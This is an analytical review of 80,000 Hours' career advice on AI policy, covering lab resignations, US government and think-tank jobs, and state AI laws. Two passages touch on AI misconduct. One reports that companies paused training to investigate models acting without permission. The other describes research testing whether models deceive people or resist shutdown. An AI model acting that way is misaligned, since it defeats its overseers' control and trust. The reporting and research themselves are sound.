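By 2026 company jobs had become a marginal part of the advice on policy research. In its current guide to that work, 80,000 Hours names and describes think tanks, nonprofits and government bodies where readers might apply, but lists no specific companies under "AI companies". It says governance research at a company may offer real influence over how that company handles risk, but warns that the work may also help make AI more capable, and tells readers to consult the review of company jobs before they apply.

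80,000 Hours did not want everyone already at these companies to leave. *What should you do next?*, a page that accompanies its video about OpenAI, told company staff that they had rare influence that might soon disappear. It gave three examples from OpenAI. Current employees had raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. The other two examples were former employees, praised for work they did after leaving. Jade Leung, who once led governance work there, had become chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, had founded the AI Futures Project and co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast.

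In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, and that Anthropic's staff had but were locked in a race they believed they had to win because no rival would be as careful.

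Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

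In both versions of its review, 80,000 Hours warned that people who joined an AI company might come to take the risks less seriously. Senior staff at Anthropic seem to have taken the risks very seriously and carried on anyway. If so, persuading colleagues that AI is dangerous will achieve little, because many of them already believe it. A policy team would have to change the company's incentives, which depend heavily on competitors and governments.

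Other departures followed the same pattern. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and announced that he was moving to METR, the independent evaluator. Around the start of October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) that Robinson had argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's job was the closest of the three to policy, since Coxon and Benton did technical work.

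On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that each company had to build the most powerful AI before its rivals did. He said he had once played down the dangers so that he could continue research he loved, and asked readers to consider whether they were doing the same. Bengio was also recruiting, since he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and needs researchers.

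An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, makes a more practical case against joining a lab. It argues that no lab has a workable method for controlling AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change that. Someone who did make an important discovery might also have signed an agreement not to take it outside the company.

### The case for staying

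Bengio accepted that there were "real reasons to continue", above all that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. 80,000 Hours had already argued that staff can study stronger models, use more computing power and work alongside the teams that must apply the safety policies staff write. It also argued that a responsible company at the front of the field could set standards, credibly warn the world of danger and lobby for good rules more effectively than one that was behind.

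Its review links to two essays on the question. In one, "Ten people on the inside", Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, imagined a company that is in a hurry and cares little about catastrophe. He argued that even there, about ten worried employees with a modest amount of computing power could put in place safeguards that take little money or effort. The scandals at OpenAI do little to weaken this argument, because it does not depend on the company being good. But the safeguards must be undemanding enough for managers to tolerate, and the argument applies better to engineers than to policy staff, who usually need someone else to act on their proposals.

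The other essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), is by Joe Carlsmith, who had spent almost seven years at the foundation, where he led a team that investigated the risks of advanced AI. He moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude. The job also includes helping to design the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which outsiders can criticise but can't write without the company's agreement.

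Staff can also pressure their employers without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, partly in response to this concern, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Both companies were reportedly still developing more powerful models.

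Resigning can attract more attention than staying. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and that the companies' chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown. But a resignation can usually make news only once, and Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss because Hubinger and Marks confirmed parts of it from inside.

Whether policy staff should stay at an AI company depends a good deal on their job. Outsiders cannot easily replace the work of those who write the rules for testing and releasing models. The case for staying is weaker for company lobbyists, because independent groups can also brief lawmakers and do not have to defend an employer's interests.

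80,000 Hours does not appear to have changed its advice on company jobs since the resignations. In early September 2026, its review of these jobs was still dated August 2024 and had received only small edits, such as the new name of CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. It still listed the leading companies "as of summer 2024" and described Yann LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, although he had left. 80,000 Hours tells readers that the value of these jobs may depend heavily on how responsible the company is, but its assessment of the companies is mostly two years old. Its most recent writing puts more weight on outside pressure. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published on 25 November, argued that the public as a whole could probably affect the outcome even more than the AI companies could.

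## Government and think tanks after the 2025 change of US administration

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and froze federal civilian hiring. Biden's order, from October 2023, had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and had told federal agencies to recruit AI specialists. 80,000 Hours had cited government readiness when it ranked governance first in August 2024, and the order was one of the clearest signs of that readiness.

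People who had just joined the federal government on the review's advice were easier to dismiss than established staff, because new civil servants usually serve a probationary period of one or two years. In February 2025 the administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, counted about 317,000 departures that year, roughly one in seven federal employees outside the postal service, and 68,000 new hires. Many of those who left had accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign.

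In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI still tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and also assesses foreign systems. The institute's model evaluators could therefore continue doing similar work if they kept their jobs. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers.

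In February 2025 Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows Program, one of the main routes into government, which had brought people with graduate degrees into federal agencies since the 1970s. 80,000 Hours still recommended the fellowship in its guide to policy research in July 2026. It also named the program in June in a new career review, *AI policy in the US government*, but by October it had removed the name from that sentence.

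Some federal AI jobs were still available. In June 2026 the Effective Altruism website advertised a post at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, with a salary of $169,279. The person hired would lead a team writing AI policy for federal agencies and coordinate with Congress on legislation. The job was for an experienced manager, so it was of little use to someone who had hoped to start as a fellow.

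### An old review and a new strategy

80,000 Hours did not revise the main review of its top-ranked career path to take account of any of this, as far as its archive shows. In June 2026 it still listed the review's latest update as August 2024, almost two years earlier and during the Biden presidency. A substantial later update should have been listed, though small edits might not have been.

The companion article, "Working in US AI policy", was even older. In it, 80,000 Hours still told readers that the government was "somewhat keen to hire", a judgement from July 2023 that made little sense during a hiring freeze. Between late November 2025 and August 2026, 80,000 Hours added a note at the top directing readers to a newer guide.

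80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but now thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were settled. It planned to learn and publish more about the risks, do more headhunting and work faster.

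80,000 Hours would write almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI, though older articles would stay up. A forum user, Rocky, replied that it should have launched the AI project under a separate name and kept the broad careers service, which newer groups could not easily replace. Rocky added that the world would need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics even if AGI was five years away. A staff member answered that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that the existing site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was.

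80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and later committed to it further. In 2025 it said its job board would continue to list jobs outside AI because doing so took little away from the search for AI jobs. In 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, citing faster AI progress than the board's manager had expected.

Readers who wanted policy careers got more advice as a result, but the first thorough discussion of where to work under the new administration came eight months after the announcement.

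### The November 2025 guide

In *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours set out five rules of thumb for choosing a job:

- Build career capital early, even in a job that has nothing to do with AI. An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones but will meet people and see how policy is made.
- Start from the risk that worries you most and work back to a policy, then to the office that controls it. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse might work on liability law. Someone worried about AI systems taking control might work on compulsory safety tests.
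- Look for power, whether formal or informal. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company, while a White House office may have no such authority but can steer the agencies that do.
- Prepare for "policy windows", the short periods when a crisis or discovery makes change possible.
- Choose work that suits you, since a bad fit often ends in burnout.

The guide then covers five kinds of institution.

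| Institution | What it can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Office of the President | Set priorities for the whole executive branch and respond to a crisis within hours | About 2,000 staff, small budgets, long hours and short tenures |
| Federal departments | Apply laws, control exports, test models and fund research | Slow hiring and cautious habits |
| Congress | Pass national laws and set the budget | Few bills pass on their own, and most jobs are partisan |
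| State governments | Pass laws quickly, which large companies may then follow everywhere | Congress can override them |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Supply government with ideas, arguments and staff | No formal authority, and influence that comes in bursts |

80,000 Hours adds that in Congress, a Senate office usually matters more than a House office, a committee more than one member's staff, and the majority party more than the minority.

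The idea of policy windows best explains why 80,000 Hours keeps recommending preparation. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to people who had worked on biosecurity for years. Anyone who starts learning a subject only when a crisis begins will probably be too late to help.

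These examples all come from windows that opened, so they don't show how likely one is to open in AI while a reader is in the right job. The PATRIOT Act also shows that a government in a hurry can pass sweeping measures that many people later regret. Policy made during a window can also be reversed. The Biden White House counted more than a hundred actions that agencies had completed on schedule in the first year of the AI order, but Trump revoked the order less than three months after that count.

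If the most important decisions will come within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests specialising in AI sooner and considering congressional staff jobs. These often require only a bachelor's degree, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. It generally advises against a PhD for a policy career, since a PhD can take more than six years. A two-year master's followed by the same progression in Congress would take four or five years, leaving almost no time before those decisions.

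80,000 Hours still thought some investment in career capital was worthwhile for readers who weren't confident that AGI would arrive by about 2027. It also believed that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful in AI policy, but it gave no data on how long previous entrants had taken.

The value of credentials depended on who was president. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had an Ivy League degree, compared with 21% in Trump's first term. This weakens the short review's advice to aim to study law at Yale or Harvard, at least for readers who hope to work for a Republican administration.

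### The two career reviews of 2026

By mid-June 2026, 80,000 Hours had published separate career reviews of US government work and policy research. Its site menu on 13 June still listed "AI governance and policy" but neither of the new reviews, so the old and new reviews were both available at first. But the new reviews do not refer readers to the old one. Together with the reviews of technical governance and advocacy, they cover most of what it covered and have in effect replaced it.

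The split made the advice less useful for people outside the United States. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2023 that they consider government work in Britain or the European Union. The new government review covers only the United States, and every government body in the research review is American. The research review also includes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government, and GovAI, but both are small employers.

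The central claim of 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* is that putting a policy into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of one. Somebody has to settle the details, get agencies to agree and draft language that will survive a legal challenge. This nearly reverses Brundage's 2017 priorities. The change was reasonable, because by 2026 there were many more proposals to carry out.

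The supporting example is less convincing. Congress passed major laws on the opioid crisis in 2016 and 2018, yet deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescription drugs while illegal fentanyl was spreading. Officials could have carried out those laws perfectly and still missed much of the problem. The example supports having people in government who will notice when a threat changes, which is a slightly different job from carrying out laws. Biden's order points to another bottleneck, since agencies carried out much of it but it did not last without the next president's support.

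Party politics is hard to avoid in US policy careers. 80,000 Hours warns that even a donation can mark someone as partisan when they apply for many jobs, and can rule them out for political appointments while the other party holds the White House. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan. Career civil servants are supposed to be neutral, but according to the November 2025 guide, some analysts see political vetting in the Trump administration's new hiring rules.

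80,000 Hours nevertheless recommends campaign work as a way into Congress. In March 2026 it published a career review of US electoral politics that presents politics as a good option for people who expect transformative AI soon. The two pieces of advice are compatible, but taking a campaign job is nearly irreversible. A young Democrat who took one in 2024 would have had no realistic chance of a political appointment until 2029 at the earliest.

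Think tanks can ease this problem. According to 80,000 Hours, people who spend their careers in government often work for outside research organisations such as RAND while their party is out of power. Junior think tank jobs also give newcomers contacts and publications, and a new administration may hire a senior researcher who brings younger colleagues along. Think tanks are a less dependable way to change policy directly. The 2025 guide quotes Andrew Selee, a former think tank executive, who thought most would "fail most of the time" by that standard.

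The research review names three think tanks: RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and CSET, whose record in Washington 80,000 Hours uses to make the case for the whole path. Among the research nonprofits, it includes three that the short review had not recommended:

- the Center for AI Safety, which combines technical research with advocacy;
- Palisade Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people or resist being shut down, and tells policymakers what it finds;
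- the Secure AI Project, which promotes state and federal safety laws.

Coefficient Giving is on the same list and has funded several of the others, including RAND, Epoch AI and CSET. A researcher who moves from one to another may therefore still depend on the same funder, even though the list includes many employers. The government bodies on the list also have problems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

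### The risk of doing harm in government

80,000 Hours now considers government work more likely to do accidental harm than most other governance careers. It warns that officials might make AI safety look like the cause of one political camp, falsely reassure the public that someone is managing the risks, or hold back technology that would do a great deal of good. It argues that a bad government policy is much harder to undo than a mistaken think tank report.

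This is true of laws, but executive orders are easy to reverse, as Biden's was. The evidence for the risk of politicising the subject is stronger. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay for staff working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics saw an attempt by one wealthy network to steer policy. 80,000 Hours recommends Horizon's fellowship and relies heavily on Horizon's careers website, so its readers are exposed to the same suspicion. The removal of "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute suggests that some Republicans already associated the word with Democrats.

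The short review had recommended Pentagon jobs, and 80,000 Hours still counted the Defense Department among the especially promising departments in November 2025. By June 2026 the organization saw significant potential for harm there and said it had not recommended many of the department's jobs.

The new review does not explain the change, but a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic may have influenced it. Between the two reviews, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its ban on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or for decisions to kill without human involvement. When Anthropic refused, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, labelled it a "supply chain risk", which 80,000 Hours warned could destroy the company. 80,000 Hours still recommends working for the congressional armed services committees, where staff can scrutinise military AI without working for the Pentagon.

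Neither of the 2026 reviews gives the number of readers who applied for government or think tank posts, were hired, or lost their jobs in 2025. 80,000 Hours mentions that graduates of one recommended course, run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, have gone on to RAND, CSET and CAISI, but it does not say how many did so or how many tried.

### State governments

In 2017 Brundage valued state government jobs mainly for the experience, except in places such as California. The next two versions of the review gave these jobs little or no space, but the November 2025 guide listed state governments among the five main places to work. By 2026, the organisation thought state policy could matter in its own right, and noted that states moved faster than the federal government and had less competition for jobs. It named California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state as the best places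 to look.

California's first attempt at a major AI safety law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and allowed the state to sue those that did not. Newsom objected that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

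A year later he signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It gives the state much less power over how companies build their models than SB 1047 would have. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which sets similar transparency rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

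These laws support the higher rating for state work and show that Brundage was right to make an exception for California. They are weaker evidence about jobs in Texas, Florida or Washington state, and they don't show how much a state employee can achieve. 80,000 Hours plausibly argues that one capable person can make an unusually large difference because state offices have few technical experts. But outside groups, including the Secure AI Project and the advocacy group Encode, formally sponsored SB 53, so some of the credit belongs to people who never worked for the state.

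Encode faced anti-regulation lobbying with far more money behind it, which 80,000 Hours put at $125 million. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised that sum in 2025. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's general counsel that year, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home during dinner. The episode brought Encode more attention than it had ever had. Both state laws still passed, though in weaker forms than their sponsors first proposed.

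The federal government has been the greater threat to state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing many of these laws for ten years. Senators proposed a narrower version, which limited about $500 million in broadband funding to states that agreed not to pass new AI rules. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the measure. In December Trump issued an executive order that called for lawsuits against state AI laws, conditions on federal funding and a national framework to override state laws.

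An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 was harder for Trump to remove than Biden's order. In October 2026 80,000 Hours still described a federal override as a risk, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill from the same month showed the idea had support beyond the White House. Only Congress can settle the matter by legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee drafted the 2025 proposals, and both are on 80,000 Hours' list of places to work. A reader who wants California's law to survive might do more good working for one of those committees than in Sacramento.
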